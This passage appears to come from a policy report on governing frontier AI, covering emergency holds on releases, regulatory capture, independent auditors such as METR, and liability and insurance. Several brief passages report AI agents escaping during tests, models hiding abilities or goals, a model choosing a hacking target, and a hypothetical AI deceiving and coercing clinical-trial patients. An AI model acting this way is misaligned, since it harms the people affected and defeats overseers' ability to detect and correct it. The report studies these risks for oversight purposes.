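The Commission may also lack authority over the tests in which agents escaped. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers those tests. The Commission can reply that developers of the riskiest models must manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. If the companies win that argument, the EU could withdraw a model from sale but do little about the same model inside the laboratory. In Washington, by contrast, officials influenced what companies did this summer without clear legal authority.

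### Could officials act too hastily?

In March 1989, after an anonymous caller threatened to poison Chilean fruit, the FDA found traces of cyanide in two grapes and stopped all fruit imports from Chile. Inspectors found no more cyanide, and the FDA lifted the ban within about a week. Growers said even this short ban cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, and American courts refused to make the government compensate them. The order may still have been reasonable given the threat.

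A simple calculation helps to show how much evidence officials should need. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm that a hold would prevent, c the cost of each day's delay and t the length of the hold in days. The hold is worthwhile if its expected benefit, p × H, is greater than its cost, c × t. That means:

**p > (c × t) ÷ H**

Suppose each day of delay costs $20 million, including the benefits that users miss, and a dangerous model would do $30 billion of damage. A 30-day hold costs $600 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. A one-year hold costs $7.3 billion, so the chance must be above 24%. These figures are invented, but a longer hold always requires a higher probability of danger to justify it.

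This is a good argument for putting expiry dates on holds. Officials could impose a short hold because they can't rule out a danger, then allow the release unless they find stronger evidence. The law should spell out the higher standard for renewal, because renewal can become a formality, as it did with American surveillance powers after 2001. The calculation assumes the hold prevents the harm, but the hold may only delay it until an open-weight model catches up.

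A right of appeal is useful only if someone decides the appeal quickly, and aviation has a good procedure for this. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board whether there really was an emergency. The board answers within five days and must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. A similar board for AI could employ people who, unlike most federal judges, understand the tests. The Senate negotiators planned to let companies challenge a decision in federal court, and Jacobs and her colleagues promise due process, but neither proposal is as specific as the aviation procedure.

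Officials can keep dangerous technical details secret and still publish the type of danger, the law they are using and the date the order expires. They can give the technical evidence to the company and the appeal board in private. The June order provides for none of this. If officials had published even those three facts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, it would be easier to judge whether they treated the two companies alike.

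The consequences of a mistake also depend on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, so an emergency order will often be enough. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which makes a licence easier to justify. But smaller developers and universities depend heavily on open models, so much of the harm from a slow licensing office would fall on them. An American licensing requirement also wouldn't cover a model that a Chinese company publishes abroad.

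### Could AI companies capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees. Critics called the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act a giveaway to AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Licensing raises particular suspicion because large companies, which can most easily afford it, have asked for it. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

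One safeguard is to exempt smaller companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the July FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that spend heavily on AI research, so smaller ones would not have to navigate federal red tape. This exemption addresses the cost of entry, but it may make regulatory capture easier in another way, because a regulator that oversees about five companies will probably hire from them and depend on them for expertise.

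The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company for evidence about its own product. Licensing required Boeing to prove that the plane was safe, but the FAA relied on Boeing for much of the proof and let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on its behalf. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

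Appeals do little against regulatory capture. A company can appeal when officials block its model, but when officials wrongly approve one, the people it might harm usually don't know and may have no right to challenge the decision. Officials should therefore publish their reasons for approving a model as well as for stopping one. Approvals could also expire, so that the regulator would have to review a model again when users have found new uses for it.

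Having more than one authority also helps. By the time the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, dozens of countries had already done so, which made letting the plane fly much harder to defend. State regulators and the European Commission could put similar pressure on Washington over AI. If Congress overrode state laws, Europe could still act, but Californians and New Yorkers would lose their nearest alternative to a captured federal regulator.

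## Can outside auditors do part of a regulator's work?

CAISI, the only American agency that specialises in testing AI models, is tiny, and a larger one might come to depend on the companies it oversees. Some members of Congress therefore want private organisations to do much of the checking. In finance, listed companies already have to pay an accounting firm to check their books. But accounting firms and credit-rating agencies have shown what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays the people who judge it.

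### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sets out the most developed version of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed splitting a regulator's job in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but not the method of reaching it.
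2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of them, though it can choose which. That private regulator then writes the detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them.
4. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

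The private regulators compete on price and on how much trouble their methods cause, but they are not supposed to compete on how much safety they require, because the government has already set that.

American agencies often take years to change a rule, but a private regulator could replace an outdated test within weeks. It could also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark add that private regulators could tailor their services to countries with different requirements. They don't think such markets will work in all circumstances.

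Frontier AI may be one of the harder cases, because the government has to be able to see whether a private regulator is failing. It can count car crashes, but it can't wait for AI catastrophes. If each company has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that n company-years pass without one is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If each frontier developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which most people would find alarming, five developers would still have about a 95% chance of getting through the year without one. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk per company was below 1%, the government would need about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, which would take five companies 60 years. It would therefore have to judge private regulators on something it can observe sooner, such as whether they notice faults that someone has deliberately planted in a model.

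### What California and Congress took from the idea

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law lets the state's existing Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source, and describes a January version that would have created a state AI commission for this job.

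SB 813 keeps only part of Clark and Hadfield's design. Its final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, lets the state suspend an IVO for misleading reports or conflicts of interest. But it sets no safety outcome for IVOs to achieve and doesn't require companies to hire an IVO. IVOs must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any particular company.

The law is also slow to start. The California State Senate says it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency then has another year to decide how IVOs should apply and what standards they must meet. The agency must review those standards regularly, which may help later.

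A company does have some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues it over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that it was audited to a recognised standard, though this doesn't settle the case. An early draft would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Dropping that defence was sensible, because a company could have bought legal protection from the most lenient certifier.

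Newsom also signed AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

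In Congress, the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte's July FRONTIER Act kept independent audits, with duties that depended on the developer's size. OpenAI supports the act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan's November revision and Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) for testing.

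### Why lenient auditors win business

SB 813 lets an AI company pay its own IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different IVO the next year. An IVO that knows this has a reason to be lenient even without a bonus.

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem. Let V be the profit it expects from the client in future years, and q the chance that an honest report loses the client. Let d be the chance that someone discovers a dishonest report, and L what the auditor would then lose in fines, damages and reputation. For an auditor that cares only about money, honesty pays if:

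**d × L > q × V**

As an invented example, suppose a client is worth $50 million to an auditor and an honest report has a 50% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor $25 million on average. If outsiders have only a 5% chance of catching a false report, the auditor must stand to lose more than $500 million if caught for honesty to be the better financial choice. The problem may be especially bad in frontier AI. There are so few possible clients that losing one could ruin a specialist auditor, and the chance of catching a false report may be low because outsiders can't inspect the models themselves.

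Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, show this incentive at work. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's changed first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between the two changes as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

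More competition seems to have made the problem worse. A third agency, Fitch, gained market share from the late 1990s. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings were more generous and worse at predicting defaults where Fitch had a larger market share. Competition improves a service only in the ways its buyer cares about, and the buyers of ratings wanted high ones. Regulatory markets could have the same problem, because they rely on competition to improve the tests.

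The worst results came in the mortgage market, where a few banks brought the agencies a huge amount of repeat business. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Payment was one cause, and another was the agencies' assumption, built into their models, that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But an agency that depended on the banks' business had little reason to question it.

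The threat of losing a licence did not prevent this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had recognised the big agencies since 1975, and it did not withdraw recognition from any of the three largest after the crisis. Investors and many financial rules depended on their ratings, so removing an agency would have been very disruptive. Clark and Hadfield's fourth step could fail for the same reason if only two or three organisations can audit a frontier model.

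### What happened when factories in Gujarat could not choose their auditors

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Gujarat already required factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state's pollution regulator.

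For two years, the researchers worked with that regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with several changes at once:

- *Assignment*: the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- *Pay*: auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so no factory could reward or punish them.
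- *Re-checks*: independent technical staff visited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards and took the same measurements again.
- *Rewards for accuracy*: in the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, so many of them were probably invented.

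Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest auditing therefore helped partly because the regulator was willing to act on the reports.

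The formula suggests why the reforms worked. Random assignment and central payment brought q close to zero, and the re-checks raised d. In the invented example, raising d from 5% to 50% would cut the necessary loss from $500 million to $50 million, and an auditor with no client to lose would need almost no threat. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, since most were introduced together.

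A chimney is also much easier to re-check than an AI model. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney on similar days, but they could honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A regulator should therefore be slow to punish an AI auditor just because a second team disagrees, but it could more fairly punish one that reported tests it never ran.

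### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has come closest to auditing a frontier developer in public. On 20 October 2026 it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

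Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that conclusion on eight main claims. For example, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have shown up in tests, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

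The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability is the least reassuring of the possible reasons, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

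Jurkovic and colleagues based this "relatively lightweight" review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not confirm that Anthropic had chosen its evidence fairly, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

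Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. It asked for minor changes, which did not alter the conclusions.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team much better access, similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it could demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

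On 5 November METR, which had access to extensive private data, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

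The public saw little of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those announced in October. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

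Some critics don't think METR counts as an independent check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that METR's people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accounting firm would have to keep staff with close personal ties to a client off the audit.

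METR's published work is a partial answer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Its criticism of Anthropic and its refusal of payment suggest independent judgement. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement if it found METR's reports too harsh, and METR could do nothing except disclose that.

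### What an AI audit needs

These cases suggest five conditions for an AI audit, covering access, assignment, pay, publication and liability.

*Access* should extend to unreleased models, training data, internal logs and staff. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the difference makes sense, because training data can reveal things that a model conceals in conversation.

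Access is also useless if the company has kept no records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) criticised the July FRONTIER Act for not requiring records made at the time of each decision, and argued that oversight would therefore begin too late. Companies should have to log their safety tests and decisions as they happen, in a form they can't secretly edit.

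*Assignment* should be up to a public body, which could draw auditors by lot from a qualified list. Few teams are qualified, and learning how a company works takes months, so a fixed term of perhaps three years makes more sense than a new draw for every model. The financial industry has resisted this reform. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning credit rating agencies to complex securities, and to adopt one unless it found something better. The SEC studied the idea but never adopted a system.

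*Pay* should come from a common fund, at a rate that covers thorough work. The AI companies could pay into the fund, as long as none of them controlled an individual auditor's fee. Part of the money should pay for re-checks, which would suit a small government agency such as CAISI. It probably could not test every frontier model thoroughly, but it might be able to repeat a random sample of the auditors' work. The United States adopted a similar system for accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. A public board now inspects audits of listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found significant faults in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately looked at riskier ones.

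Auditors shouldn't have other business with the company either. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic and said it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, and Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic. But Accenture has a commercial interest in customers trusting Claude, which is uncomfortably similar to Andersen's position.

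*Publication* should not need the company's permission. Some redactions are legitimate, but the full report should go to a government body that can check whether each one was necessary. The public version should at least include a note like METR's about Anthropic's redactions. Using the same method at several companies also helps readers compare them. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

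*Liability* should make an auditor pay for false or careless reports, but not for every disaster it failed to predict. Too much liability can drive auditors away. In July 2010, Congress made rating agencies more legally responsible for ratings quoted in official sales documents, and the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required those ratings for some bonds, so sales stalled until the SEC waived the requirement days later. An auditor that can show it ran the agreed tests and reported the results honestly should not be held liable.

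### Do the December commitments meet these conditions?

The six companies in the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports.

| Condition | What the December commitments provide |
|---|---|
| Access | No minimum; each company can negotiate its own terms |
| Assignment | Each company hires its own auditor |
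| Pay | No common fund or re-checks |
| Publication | No duty to publish; a board committee reviews compliance |
| Liability | No new liability for a false or careless report |

The commitments don't meet the assignment condition, and they leave the other four conditions to the companies. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly consulting firm on 31 December and showing it a few documents. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better on access and publication, but Anthropic chose it, and the accord doesn't require the other five companies to match it.

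Four weeks was also very little time to create a pool of auditors, let alone a system for assigning them. Using imperfect auditors in January may be more useful than waiting for perfect ones until 2028, when California's IVOs might just be starting. But companies and auditors will get used to whatever contracts they sign this month, and the rating agencies kept their way of charging for decades, even after the 2008 crisis. The Super Intelligence Force could still ask the six companies, without a new law, to limit these first contracts to a year and to let their auditors disclose any redactions.

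## Can liability and insurance work without foresight?

Liability can apply to the companies that build AI models and to their auditors. It requires less foresight from governments than most other mechanisms, because no regulator has to predict what a model will do. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for the danger itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that companies have this reason before a release, when they can still test the model and build in protections.

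In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand a risk better than officials do. It works badly when companies can't afford to pay for the harm, or when their victims are unlikely to sue them successfully. AI companies know more about their models than officials do, but they might be unable to pay for the worst harms, and victims may struggle to prove who caused the harm.

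### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

**B < P × L**

Negligence therefore still needs some foresight. Courts generally don't hold a company negligent for a kind of harm that no reasonable company would have foreseen. They also have to decide, perhaps years later, which tests a careful developer would have run, and AI has few settled standards for this.

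Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A developer that had run every known test would still have to pay for any harm it caused, which gives it a reason to invent better tests or delay a risky project. It still couldn't guard against a danger it had no way of discovering.

The main argument against strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. If a medical model saves lives, its developer earns a subscription fee, which may be tiny compared with the damages for one death. Strict liability for every harm could therefore keep useful products off the market. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) limits strict liability to catastrophic harm. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove a defect, and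 developers could not use contracts to shift liability to their customers.

### The judgement-proof problem

Shavell described a more basic weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount. If care costs c and leaves a probability p of harm H, a company with assets A chooses the level of care that minimises:

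**c + p × (the smaller of H and A)**

Society's cost is c + p × H. This equals the company's cost only if the company could pay for the whole harm.

Suppose a precaution costing $10 million a year cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion harm from 2% to 1%. This reduces society's expected losses by $50 million a year. But a company with $500 million in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by just $5 million a year. The company declines to spend the $10 million, even under strict liability. The precaution would make financial sense for the company only if its assets exceeded $1 billion.

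The largest AI companies could pay for a $5 billion harm, but a small firm that adapts an open-weight model probably couldn't. No developer could probably pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. A high share price would be little help, since the shares would probably collapse after the disaster.

### Insurance, punitive damages and pooled cover

One remedy is *compulsory insurance*. If the company in the example had to insure the other $4.5 billion, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $45 million a year. The insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount, which would make the precaution worthwhile. This works only if the insurer can check that the company takes the precaution.

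Texas tried something similar when it required oil and gas producers to post bonds for the cost of cleaning up their wells. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that small producers' environmental record improved substantially. Some of the worst small producers left the industry, while most large producers operated much as before.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) centres on punitive damages for near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The developer can afford to compensate the patients for their injuries, but the same fault in a more powerful system could cause a disaster that nobody could pay for. Under Weil's proposal, courts would add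 punitive damages to reflect this larger risk.

Suppose the company in the example has two near misses a year without the precaution and one with it, and that there are 100 near misses for every expected disaster. Its assets would fall $4.5 billion short of covering a disaster, so it should pay $45 million in punitive damages for each near miss. The precaution then saves the company $45 million a year in punitive damages and $5 million in ordinary liability, which equals the $50 million it saves society.

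Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to disasters, and a judge's guess could be wrong by a factor of ten. American law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally reserve them for reckless or malicious conduct, though legislators could change that rule. Legislators could not change the constitutional limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. The Hugging Face breach did little economic damage, so even nine times that amount might be small.

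Heavy damages also give companies a reason to hide near misses. The aviation reporting system gets so many reports because it protects people who admit honest mistakes. Courts could reduce the damages for companies that report an incident promptly, but that would also weaken Weil's incentive.

*Pooled cover* exists in the American nuclear industry. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more. Its present system has three layers:

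1. The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for the site.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, in instalments.
3. Above a total of roughly $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

The pool gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants, and the industry's own insurer has used the ratings in setting premiums. The pool wasn't the only motive, because the operators also feared stricter regulation. The pool has never had to pay out. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer of coverage.

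About five frontier developers could form a similar pool, which would hold $100 billion if each pledged $20 billion. But a legal cap like the one in Price-Anderson would recreate the judgement-proof problem, since developers would have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, which is well over $100 billion and many times what the American nuclear pool could pay.

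### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Underground tanks at petrol stations can leak into drinking water. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied a natural experiment in Michigan, which closed a state fund that paid for cleaning up these leaks. Tank owners then had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for leak-prone tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20% because owners replaced or closed bad tanks before they failed.

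Workers' compensation, the reform Ogburn used to illustrate cultural lag, also seems to have made employers more careful. Large employers with more accidents pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American job deaths would be at least a fifth higher without the system.

Insurance can make people less careful if it pays for their mistakes. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states over nearly three decades and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to improve their customers' behaviour.

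Liability and insurance have worked where accidents are frequent and insurers can assess the risk, for example from a tank's age. Routine AI errors may fit that description, but AI catastrophes don't, because the record is too short for insurers to price them. A government would have the same difficulty in judging private regulators.

### What AI insurers cover

Insurers have begun to sell cover for ordinary AI failures. The German company Munich Re has insured promises about the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay when a chatbot performs much worse than it did at the start. Another start-up, AIUC, insures AI agents and audits them against its own safety standard, which gives customers a commercial reason to pass the audit.

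General insurers have been more cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business whose policy includes such an exclusion may have to buy separate cover or pay for the damage itself.

The insurance cover available to developers has also been small compared with the possible claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books was at least five times as large. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that led to thousands of claims at once. Compulsory cover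 for frontier models would therefore need a risk pool, a government guarantee or a much larger insurance market.

### Current law and proposals

American victims can already sue under existing law, and courts are working out how it applies to AI. In 2025 a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over the death of a teenager who had used the company's chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as a sign that judges are starting to see AI systems as products. But according to a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), courts have applied product law to software inconsistently because that law developed around physical goods.

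In California, since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

Several proposals in Congress would make suits easier:

- A Senate bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI LEAD Act*, would let people sue developers in federal court. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), they could sue over defective designs and missing warnings. A business that misused or altered an AI system could also be liable, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. This partly addresses the judgement-proof problem, because the victim may have someone else to sue when the developer has no money.
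- Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. It would matter most to victims like Hugging Face, which was a bystander to OpenAI's test.
- The SAFE AI Act draft has a rule on unintended actions by models. American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break into systems knowingly, and it is hard to show such intent when a model chose the target. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties for violations, but a penalty normally goes to the government and does not compensate the victim.

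Some senators from both parties also want makers and users of advanced models to face criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prison could deter an executive whose company could never pay for a disaster. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, so criminal law would probably leave many honest misjudgements unpunished.

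Other proposals would reduce companies' liability in return for good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. A company that doesn't fear a lawsuit may be more open about its failures, but victims lose their claims, and the public has to rely on the audits instead. Immunity is also hard to take back. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from most lawsuits over their users' posts. It is still in force 30 years later, though a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would repeal it two years after the bill's enactment, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

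The European Union's revised product liability law will soon make some claims easier. It covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026, and lets a judge presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only over products on the market, so neither Hugging Face nor any other victim of an unreleased prototype could use it. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law, partly because some happened during testing.

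### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. The company introduced parental controls in September, about a month later, which is faster than any AI law has changed a product. It had already been working on protections for teenagers, but the suit and the publicity probably sped up that work.

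A binding decision takes much longer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages. The eight states sued 18 months after Raine's death, and OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o, the model he used, from ChatGPT in February. Judges may rule on an obsolete product, as they did in the Microsoft case.

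Lawsuits can help institutions learn even before a verdict. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents and test results that it would not otherwise publish. Settlements often stop this process. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot was defective.

Slow courts would matter less if companies were sure they would eventually pay, but a distant payment is a weak deterrent. A company that expects to earn 15% a year on its investments can cover a bill due in five years by investing about half that amount today. The bill may also shrink. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. In 2008, 19 years after the spill, the Supreme Court limited the damages to about $500 million.

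### Unclear causes and harms beyond compensation

AI can make it hard to identify who caused a harm. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may connect it to a customer's files before a criminal misuses it. If the criminal used several models, or an open-weight model that left no records, the victim may never find out which developer to sue.

This weakens the incentive even for a rich company. In the earlier example, a company with more than $5 billion in assets would save $50 million by taking the precaution. If victims could prove their case only 20% of the time, the company would save $10 million, which is what the precaution costs. Requiring developers to keep logs would help, as would presuming causation when a developer has failed to keep them.

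For the largest harms, a court may have no useful remedy. Money can't bring back the dead, and after a disaster that destroyed society there might be no court left to hear a claim. Weil's near-miss damages are meant to make developers pay for that risk in advance, but they can do so only if smaller accidents with the same cause as the disaster happen first.

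## Can citizens' assemblies and AI tools improve public judgement?

No court can undo the largest harms from AI, so someone has to decide in advance how much risk of them is acceptable. Testers can estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but they have no special authority to decide whether holding it back to prevent the hacking of a hospital is worth delaying a medical advance, especially when the people who benefit are not the people who lose out.

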